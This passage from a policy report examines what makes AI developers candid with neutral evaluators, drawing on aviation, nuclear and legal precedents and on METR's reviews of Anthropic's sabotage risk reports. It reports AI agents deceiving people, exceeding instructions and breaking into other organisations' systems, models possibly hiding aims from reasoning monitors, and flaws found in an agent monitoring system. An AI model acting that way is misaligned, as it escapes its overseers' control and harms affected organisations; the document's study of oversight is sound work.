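The FAA calls a report "sole-source" if the agency has no other evidence of the event. These reports are the best sign of candour, because a pilot who kept quiet would probably have escaped any penalty. Airlines with these programmes have generally described most of their reports as sole-source, so fear of being caught is unlikely to be the main motive for reporting.

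The FAA's own scheme received almost no reports in 1975, although it too promised leniency, and the agency had to hand the work to NASA. Two decades later, pilots were filing reports that an FAA official would read. The later programmes made a more detailed promise, and a union representative sat on the committee to check whether the FAA kept it. This suggests that pilots in 1975 may have objected less to the FAA's power than to having only its word on how it would use it.

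The regulator's presence is one of several differences. Many airlines remove the pilot's name before the committee sees the report. Airlines also send copies to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, so a pilot whom the committee turns down may still qualify for relief under NASA's scheme.

Fear of an employer can deter reporting as much as fear of a regulator. The pilots' reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union disagreed over disciplining pilots who had made reports. An engineer at an AI company might be reluctant to describe a colleague's rerun to a panel that included a manager, even if the regulator had promised immunity.

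### Opinions on reactors that nobody has built

Nuclear regulators in Canada and Britain review reactor designs before anyone applies to build them. These reviews come closer than any other scheme to a non-binding opinion on a safety case, but the regulator that reviews the design would also be the one to enforce the rules later.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's vendor design review is optional, and the reactor's designer pays for it. In the first phase, the Commission's staff assess whether the designer understands Canadian requirements and intends to meet them. In the second, they look for fundamental barriers to licensing, meaning problems serious enough to stop the design from getting a licence. In an optional third phase, they follow up on particular topics. The staff publish a summary, while the designer receives the detailed findings.

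The opinion is not binding: the commissioners who decide on licences can disagree with the staff, and a power company that wants to build the reactor must still submit a full application. In March 2023 the staff reported no fundamental barriers to licensing GE Hitachi's BWRX-300, a small reactor, but listed areas that needed more work. In April 2025, after a separate review and public hearings, the commissioners licensed Ontario Power Generation to build one.

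Britain's Generic Design Assessment goes into more detail and usually takes several years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the designer's safety case, while environmental regulators review waste and discharges. The assessment now has three steps. The parties agree on the scope, the regulators look for fundamental problems, and then specialists examine the evidence. Regulators send routine queries and formally record more serious shortfalls as observations or, in the worst cases, issues. The designer publishes its safety case with commercial and security details removed, and the public can comment.

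A successful designer receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, normally valid for ten years. It means the regulator considers the generic design suitable for building in Britain, but the operator still needs a licence to build on a particular site and can face new questions about, for example, flooding or its own competence. The regulator would nevertheless find it embarrassing to reverse its public position without new evidence, which makes the confirmation more valuable to the designer and the regulator less neutral later.

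Early objections changed at least one design. In 2009 British regulators raised a formal issue about the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), designed by the French company Areva, because its ordinary control systems and safety systems were so closely connected that one failure might affect both. Three AI safeguards have the same problem if there is a code that none of them can read. Areva agreed to add a backup safety system that does not rely on computers, and the regulators accepted the design in December 2012, before construction began on Hinkley Point C, the British plant that uses the design.

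The regulators found this problem by studying the design, without needing Areva to admit to it. Designers hand over thousands of pages because they cannot sell a reactor without a licence, and an omission discovered years later could cost them much more. They also have little to be punished for at this stage, because they have not yet built a reactor that could violate any rules. The reviews therefore show that companies will share their plans with a body that can later reject them, but not that they would volunteer a damaging test result to a body that could fine them for it.

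Selection affects these reviews as well. Designers choose whether to enter, and two of the four designs in the first British round had dropped out by the end of 2008. The designs that reach a verdict are those their designers still hope to build.

In most countries, AI developers need no licence and can release a model after an unfavourable opinion. They also work much faster. The EPR's assessment took about five years, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. Developers could still copy the assessment's early timing by showing a reviewer their planned safeguards and tests before they finish training, when changes are easy to make and there are no results yet to hide.

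### Power, leniency and fear

| Scheme | Can the recipient punish? | What disclosure brings | Another explanation for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | No | A deleted name and relief from some penalties | Unions endorsed the scheme |
| Airline action programmes | The FAA sits on the committee | A written promise of no fine or suspension | NASA also receives the reports |
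| The EPA's Audit Policy | Yes | No punitive fine, and perhaps fewer inspections | Inspectors visit sites with more violations |
| Reactor design reviews | It can later refuse a licence | Warning of problems before construction | Designers who expect to fail may not enter |

Only the move from the FAA to NASA gives much support to the idea that the recipient must lack the power to punish, and the airline programmes are evidence against it. There is better evidence for leniency, from the pilots and from the states that granted immunity. The evidence for fear comes mainly from studies of inspections, where it is hardest to rule out that inspectors went to the worst sites.

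To encourage disclosure, the regulator also has to forgive more of the fine as the chance of detection falls. If a violator that stays silent has a 1% chance of being caught, the regulator has to forgive more than 99% of the fine, which includes letting the violator keep nearly all the profit from the violation.

A regulator may well have little chance of finding a test result that only three engineers know about. It could improve that chance by inspecting the developer's records. It could also encourage disclosure by forgiving almost all of the fine, but that would reward developers for breaking the rules. A neutral evaluator can help the developer with the problem before it becomes a violation, which a fine reduction cannot do.

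Regulators could test how much fear contributes to what companies disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the EPA announce, in selected areas, that disclosing will not affect a company's chance of inspection. If companies there stopped reporting minor violations, they had probably been reporting them in the hope of fewer inspections. An AI regulator could go further by choosing at random which developers' test logs to inspect each year, then comparing what inspected and uninspected developers volunteer afterwards. But with so few frontier developers, it would need many years or a much larger group of companies to learn anything reliable.

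## Published independent reviews of AI developers' safety cases

Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that cannot fine or license anyone, has published several reviews of Anthropic's arguments that its AI models are safe. These reviews are the closest real examples of a neutral evaluator assessing a frontier AI safety case before a regulator does. They also record some of Anthropic's answers to METR's questions, including one wrong answer that Anthropic later corrected.

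### The pilot review of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, defining sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it did not argue that the risk fell below a preset level, but the document is structured like a safety case. Anthropic concluded that the risk is very low but not negligible, based on three general claims: the models are unreliable at long, complex tasks, cannot reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and are unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. It also listed nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model tampering with its successors' training data, and argued that each added little risk.

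METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the review worked. The review officially began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft report, although a few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier versions. Anthropic also gave the team a draft review by an internal Anthropic group, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below one of its own danger thresholds. METR and Anthropic communicated in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

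METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. One item states that the developer knows of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's independent abilities could be. This item is broad enough to cover the worrying rerun in the earlier example, but only if the person filling in the checklist knows about the rerun. METR published the ten assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

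To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR privately contact the volunteers and other employees. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

One interview will probably miss a problem that few employees know about. If 300 employees work on a model and three of them know about a worrying rerun, an interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 1% chance of reaching one of the three. Fifteen interviews would raise that to about 14%, and the employee would still have to mention the rerun. An evaluator therefore gains more by finding out who ran the tests and asking to interview them than by interviewing more volunteers.

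METR also asked for more detail on five topics, one of which led to the correction. On the others, Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitoring and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It said little at first about how it estimated the growth in computing power between models. It later gave more detail, but METR could not verify the estimates directly. Anthropic also said it had received no reports of staff breaking its safety policy in ways related to sabotage.

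### A wrong answer and its correction

Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's safety argument relied partly on people and software reading it. This reasoning becomes a less reliable guide if training rewards or penalises the model for what it writes there. In its checklist answers, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information on the problem when it released another model, Haiku 4.5.

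The sequence of events suggests that Anthropic was more likely unaware of the pressure than concealing it. A company that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated its first answer, which METR had little means of disproving. Anthropic instead investigated and reported a result that weakened its own case. In its report, Anthropic attributed the mistake to internal miscommunications that became clear only when METR asked.

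A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic already knew the truth and corrected the answer before an employee could. METR had asked Anthropic to let employees see the checklist answers and wanted to interview some of them. To rule out this reading, an outsider would have to know when the people responsible for the answer first learned about the pressure. It is also possible that nobody had checked because nobody needed to know. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, companies sometimes avoid looking for problems, but there is no sign that Anthropic did so deliberately.

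If Anthropic did not know, METR got the fact by asking a specific question and following up for details, not by promising secrecy. Secrecy, or METR's lack of power, may still have influenced what Anthropic did once it had the answer. Anthropic could have fixed the text without telling METR why, or left it alone.

Telling METR about the training pressure also hurt Anthropic's case. One of the significant issues in the published review is that the model might have bad aims without writing them down, and METR cites the training pressure as a reason to take this more seriously. But the harm was small, because METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Anthropic might have been slower to investigate if the answer could have led to a large fine, but the review can't show whether this is true.

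One of METR's five follow-ups therefore produced a correction. METR picked topics that looked important or unclear, so this one-in-five rate can't be generalized to all of Anthropic's answers. The answers METR did not pursue may also contain errors.

### What Anthropic changed before publication

According to METR, an earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of these 12 were new, so the two sides settled more than 11 of the original 23.

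These counts measure how much the document improved, not how candid Anthropic was, because a developer can settle an issue by disclosing a damaging fact, explaining a point more clearly, or claiming less.

METR also reviewed the passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. These were fairly small and covered technical details of training and data filtering. METR thought Anthropic was justified on balance in withholding them, but wanted readers to learn more about why Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power, but did not include the estimate.

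A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication. METR's informal understanding was that the check was meant to catch leaks, not to approve the review's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that it did not think its current practices would hold up against a developer trying to game the review. This puts the pilot near the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. It also limits what the correction can prove, since a process that a dishonest developer could defeat will mostly catch honest mistakes.

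### Better arguments, but the same gaps in the evidence

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, concerns Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, and METR asked about more than two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic its draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR doesn't mention a checklist or staff interviews in its account of the process.

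METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the February version, because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing both is better than what happened in 2025, when readers learned how many issues had been resolved but not what they were. If an evaluator publishes only its final opinion, a developer that submits a poor safety case and copies in the evaluator's corrections looks as competent as one that got it right the first time.

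After the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic's argument relied largely on the assumption that bad goals would come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. METR thought other stages of training could produce them too. The second was that Anthropic should say more clearly, preferably in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

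Both are faults in the argument, but the gaps in the evidence were harder to close. In October 2025 METR had warned that a model might recognise when it was being tested, in which case its good behaviour would prove little. It had also recommended better ways of establishing an upper limit on a model's capabilities. These were still METR's two main concerns about the report in March 2026. A developer can repair an argument in three weeks but may need months to run new experiments. An evaluation that starts just before a regulator has to decide will therefore tend to improve how the safety case is written more than it improves safety.

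Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit was a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants believed that improved tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR found in another document that Anthropic published with the model that three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that being singled out had put pressure on them.

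Anyone who read only the risk report would have missed the original answers, though Anthropic had not hidden them. METR found them by comparing two documents, without needing a confidential conversation. A company and its employees can also differ in candour, and the five employees surveyed may have been franker in their original answers.

In private conversation, Anthropic also told METR that an automated check for bad incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that it had given these a basic human review. The failed checks left METR with some uncertainty, which the human review substantially reduced. Anthropic also said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This disclosure made METR slightly less concerned about that ability but slightly more concerned that other experiments contained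 mistakes nobody had caught.

METR dropped some issues entirely because of private explanations from Anthropic that never appeared in the risk report. METR marked these cases, so readers know that it accepted an explanation, but they cannot judge the explanation for themselves.

METR agreed in the end that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but an evaluator working before release would not have had it. Inferring safety from the lack of a major incident also resembles the belief that misled the Nimrod's reviewers.

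### Right conclusion, inadequate case

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this.

The section relied on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not address the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, before automating all of it.

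METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields.

An evaluator should give separate verdicts on whether the developer has proved its conclusion and whether the conclusion is probably true. A regulator that heard only that the evidence was inadequate might assume the model was dangerous. If it heard only that METR agreed with the developer's conclusion, it might accept the same kind of argument for the next model, when the reassuring outside evidence may no longer exist.

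METR again published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines described in the update. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used private material from the March review, including Anthropic's replies to its two dozen questions. A developer's answers for one review can therefore help an evaluator write a harsher one two months later, which could make developers more guarded with an evaluator they expect to review them again. Anthropic does not seem to have been put off, since it gave METR much wider access that autumn.

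### From documents to systems

A developer's documents contain only what somebody at the company knew and wrote down. During 2026, METR began working directly with the models and systems, which made it less dependent on what developers chose to say.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that METR published in May. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they were using those models. METR assessed each company's overall situation rather than a single model at release.

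METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, explains that each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the project. Covering four companies in one report could also help with candour if the text does not reveal which company has a given weakness.

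Companies privately told METR about some incidents in which their AI agents had deceived people or gone beyond their instructions. METR combined these with incidents from public documents and its own tests. So developers sometimes give a neutral evaluator bad news they have not published. The number of incidents they did not report is unknown, as it is for the pilots who report to NASA.

METR still had to rely on the companies' word for some facts, including that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's mistake in 2025 shows that a company can be sincere and wrong about such facts. A company whose training had this effect by accident could also truthfully say that it was not intentional.

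Testing a developer's systems directly can reveal flaws that the developer could not have disclosed because it did not know about them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe what they consider the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In it, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR says this kind of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed, though it made that claim when writing to its donors.

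The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

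The investigators asked OpenAI how it had put together the data it gave them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had limitations. An evaluator working only from a finished report would probably miss such limitations. A company in an emergency might well send whatever it can find first, so the limitations are not evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything.

### Promises of employee-like access

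In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. He argued that they would receive as much paperwork as employees do and would spend most of their time keeping up with it. More access could therefore leave evaluators with too much to read. They might never reach a damaging test result that they were free to open, and the developer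 could truthfully say that it had withheld nothing.

Anthropic's first official embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

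METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which makes it less dependent on developers than a paid reviewer would be. But developers do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A developer could punish METR by withdrawing that access, which would leave it with far less to publish.

METR also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. There is no sign that METR passes on what developers tell it. But a cautious developer might ask how it separates its evaluations from its government work, since it has no enforcement role itself but advises a body that does. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes internal rules with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they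 refer to it by a codename.

Charnock and colleagues recommend firmer terms than the early assessments had. Evaluators would work at the company continuously, with the same access as comparable employees. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any other request, so the evaluator could record and question the refusal. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings.

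Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted in November that this inquiry was separate from METR's other work at the company. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. They may show more about Anthropic's candour than the reviews of risk reports do, because METR could compare what Anthropic said about the incidents with records of what its models did.

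### More access and more redaction

On 5 November METR published its most extensive work at Anthropic so far, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

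Readers can check little of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

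ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse.

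That is a plausible reason, and METR's list of redacted evidence is a good safeguard against abusing it. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's team had some internal disagreements about the results, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redacting ambiguous evidence is a bigger loss, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

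In the earlier example of an honest evaluator and a candid developer, readers learned about 42% of the serious problems the developer knew about. Suppose closer access leads the developer to reveal 80% of those problems instead of 60%, but redactions let the evaluator report only 40% of the revealed problems instead of 70%. Readers then learn about only 32%, although the evaluator knows more and its overall verdict is probably better.

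| Assessment | What METR could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist, private answers | One interview, and little means of verifying answers |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and replies to over two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto publication |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and private information | Companies chose which private evidence METR could disclose |
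| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Six days on site, with transcripts | No access to the model involved |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The table does not prove that access causes redaction, because the reviews also differ in subject. Information about how fast a company is improving its models, and why, is much more useful to competitors than an argument that an existing model will not commit sabotage. Anthropic might have redacted just as much from a shorter study of its models' improvement.

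The terms did not improve steadily either. In March, METR had hoped that Anthropic would give up its general power to veto a review and keep only the right to redact. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic still had a veto in October. They based that short review only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms agreed before the company promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

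### One report for two audiences

The November work also allows an unusual comparison between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In both, Anthropic discussed whether AI was making its research twice as fast, a kind of threshold it uses as an early warning.

Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

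METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

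On this point, Anthropic told METR more than it told everyone else. Anthropic wrote both accounts in the same month about the same facts, so differences between companies cannot explain the gap. This is the most direct evidence in any of these reviews that a developer is franker with a confidential evaluator.

However, the public version reached regulators, competitors, journalists and investors. Anthropic may have simplified it to avoid a penalty, to withhold information from competitors, or because most people do not want to read about the uncertainty in an estimate. A better test would compare both versions with a third, written for a regulator that had promised to keep it secret. If the third version matched METR's, confidentiality would probably explain why the first two differed. If it matched the public version, the regulator's power to punish would be the likely explanation.

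The comparison is also hard to interpret because fast progress, though it worries people who study safety, may well attract investors. Scripps News reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such offering ever. Disclosing fast progress therefore doesn't necessarily go against a company's interest, whereas revealing a failed safeguard would.

### Why the reviews cannot settle what causes candour

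The companies in these reviews all chose to take part. Anthropic, for example, invited METR in 2025 without being asked by a regulator. Companies that volunteer may be more candid than average with everyone, including regulators, while those with more to hide can decline. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments may make this problem worse, because well-meaning developers that take part face legal and reputational risks that those who refuse avoid.

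A developer's right to stop publication can filter the evidence again. If METR wrote six favourable reviews and four harsh ones, and developers blocked two of the harsh ones, the harsh share of published reviews would be 25% instead of 40%. There is no sign that Anthropic has ever blocked a review. In March it let METR announce that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none had appeared. But Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as a way to ease developers' worries. If such clauses became common, evaluators should at least announce each assessment when it starts.

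The published record also covers very few cases. Nearly everything in it about how a developer answered questions comes from one company's exchanges with one evaluator. The same people probably took part in several of the reviews, so each new one adds less information than a review of a different company would. No comparable developer answered the same checklist for a body that could fine it, or under a promise of secrecy from a regulator.

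METR lacked power, but it also signed nondisclosure agreements, let Anthropic check its text, took no payment, and talked to staff informally over Slack. Any of these arrangements could have made Anthropic more open. Anthropic's leaders may also have wanted the advice, as companies do in the theoretical models when an evaluator can help them fix a problem cheaply.

The growth in access during 2026 does not help distinguish between these explanations either. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers in August, and the chief executives made their promises in September, after their companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Fear of regulators could explain those promises at least as well as trust in evaluators. But Anthropic had already let a METR researcher test its monitoring in March, so fear of new penalties is unlikely to explain all of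 the growth.

METR could collect better evidence from its own work without new powers. Before sending the checklist, it could ask the developer for an open-ended account of the model's problems, as in the experiment with planted faults suggested earlier. It could then record whether the developer volunteered each damaging fact, disclosed it when asked, or admitted it only after METR found a contradiction. It could publish the totals without revealing the facts. The totals would show whether candour rose or fell as the terms of access changed, but not why a developer was candid.

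## Confidentiality, compelled disclosure and warnings to regulators

Even an evaluator that cannot fine a developer may hold evidence that someone else needs to do so. A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, so it does not stop a court from ordering them to produce documents or a regulator from asking the developer for its copy of the evaluator's opinion.

### The Capital One report

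In July 2019 the American bank Capital One confirmed a data breach. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate. Under their agreement, Mandiant took direction from the lawyers and delivered its report to them instead of to the bank. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank refused, citing the work-product rule, which protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

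Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered Capital One to hand over a cybersecurity firm's incident response report in May 2020. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld his order in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. It did so on 25 June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

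The court's test protects a report only if a lawsuit was a real likelihood when the work was done and the report would have looked substantially different without that prospect. The bank easily met the first condition, since customers were very likely to sue over the breach. It failed the second because little about the work had changed except that lawyers now supervised it. Mandiant had worked for the bank under contract since 2015, and in January 2019 the bank had ordered the same services that the new agreement described. Mandiant's first payment came from a retainer under the old contract. The bank later paid from its cybersecurity budget and relabelled those payments as legal expenses.

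Capital One argued that its lawyers had changed the investigation, which would otherwise have concentrated on repairs. For comparison, it pointed to a short report by its own cybersecurity team. But the bank had to prove that the rule applied, and the court found no evidence that Mandiant would have written anything very different without the lawyers. The bank had also used Mandiant's report for much more than its legal defence. Willkie (2020), another law firm, says the report went to about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm.

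The bank had to give the report to the plaintiffs, but under a protective order that restricts what they can do with it. Anderson refused to make the bank hand over related materials, which he said the law might still protect, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*. He acknowledged that other courts had protected similar reports, but none of the companies in those cases had in effect transferred an existing contract to its lawyers.

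An opinion on a safety case would probably be easier for plaintiffs to obtain than Mandiant's report was. A developer usually commissions one as part of preparing a release, when a lawsuit is only a possibility, and would want it even if nobody ever sued. The opinion would therefore fail both parts of the test. Other courts do not have to follow this decision, but a developer would be unwise to count on a more favourable one.

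### What an evaluator can honestly promise

Homewood and colleagues point out that a law firm could conduct the review, because many countries protect confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. But this protection exists so that clients can get legal advice, and a lawyer who advises the developer is not neutral. It also covers only what the client and lawyer say to each other, not the underlying facts. If the hypothetical developer told its lawyer about the worrying rerun, a court could still order the developer to produce the test logs.

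The federal court in Northern California protects its own evaluations with a court rule, but a private evaluator can rely only on its contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract should require the evaluator to tell the developer about any demand for the evaluator's records, unless the law forbids this, and to ask the court for a protective order. The notice would give the developer time to object, but no new legal grounds for objecting.

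The evaluator could also keep fewer records. The contract might set a date for deleting interview notes, as long as the evaluator stops deleting them once it expects a lawsuit. But without the notes, nobody can later check how the evaluator reached its opinion, or notice that the developer has changed its account.

The risk of a court order affects some disclosures much more than others. In the earlier calculation, the fine is 100, the regulator has a 20% chance of finding the flaw and the conversation has a 5% chance of leaking. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a court orders the evaluator to hand over its notes, which would bring the same fine. The combined risk from talking is then

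1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

If the evaluator's help is worth 10 and makes the flaw undetectable by other means, the developer loses 4.5 on average by telling the evaluator, still much less than the 20 it expects to lose by staying silent. If nobody can fix the flaw and the evaluator has no useful advice, the developer loses about 32 by telling the evaluator, instead of the earlier 24. So the possibility of a court order mainly discourages developers from disclosing the flaws they cannot fix, which they already had reason to hide.

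The developer may also learn of flaws through the evaluation. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can help establish negligence if it shows that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly. A developer that corrects the flaw faces less legal risk, because the review's records also show that it acted.

### What the AI laws can reach

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer. These requests go to the developer, not the evaluator, but the developer will normally have a copy of the evaluator's opinion. The Act has no exemption for documents the developer commissioned voluntarily. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but they can use what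 they learn to enforce the Act.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident generally involves actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers therefore do not usually have to report a dangerous test result, although the Commission could still ask for it.

California's SB 53 goes further. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the law requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models, by default every three months. The wording doesn't specify who makes the assessment, so it could cover a neutral evaluator's findings about internal use.

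SB 53 also requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may therefore be unable to keep an evaluation's existence secret. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might honestly say before an evaluation that its safeguards work, but the exception would not cover repeating that claim after the evaluator had shown the developer it was false.

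SB 53 usually requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count, so an evaluator's tests would rarely create a duty to report. The incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public-records law, but this exemption does not protect the evaluator's own files from a court order.

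Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Starting in 2028, auditors must check whether developers have complied with the law, including their duties concerning the framework. If a framework promises outside evaluations, the auditor will probably want to see them.

Two California laws from September 2026 deal with who may evaluate AI systems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert evaluators, who must obtain the designation by 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must sign up by 2029. Their summary mentions no rule in either law, or in SB 315, that would keep a voluntary opinion out of a lawsuit. Because a summary may leave out such a rule, a developer should have its lawyers check the statutes before relying on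 this protection or assuming that none exists.

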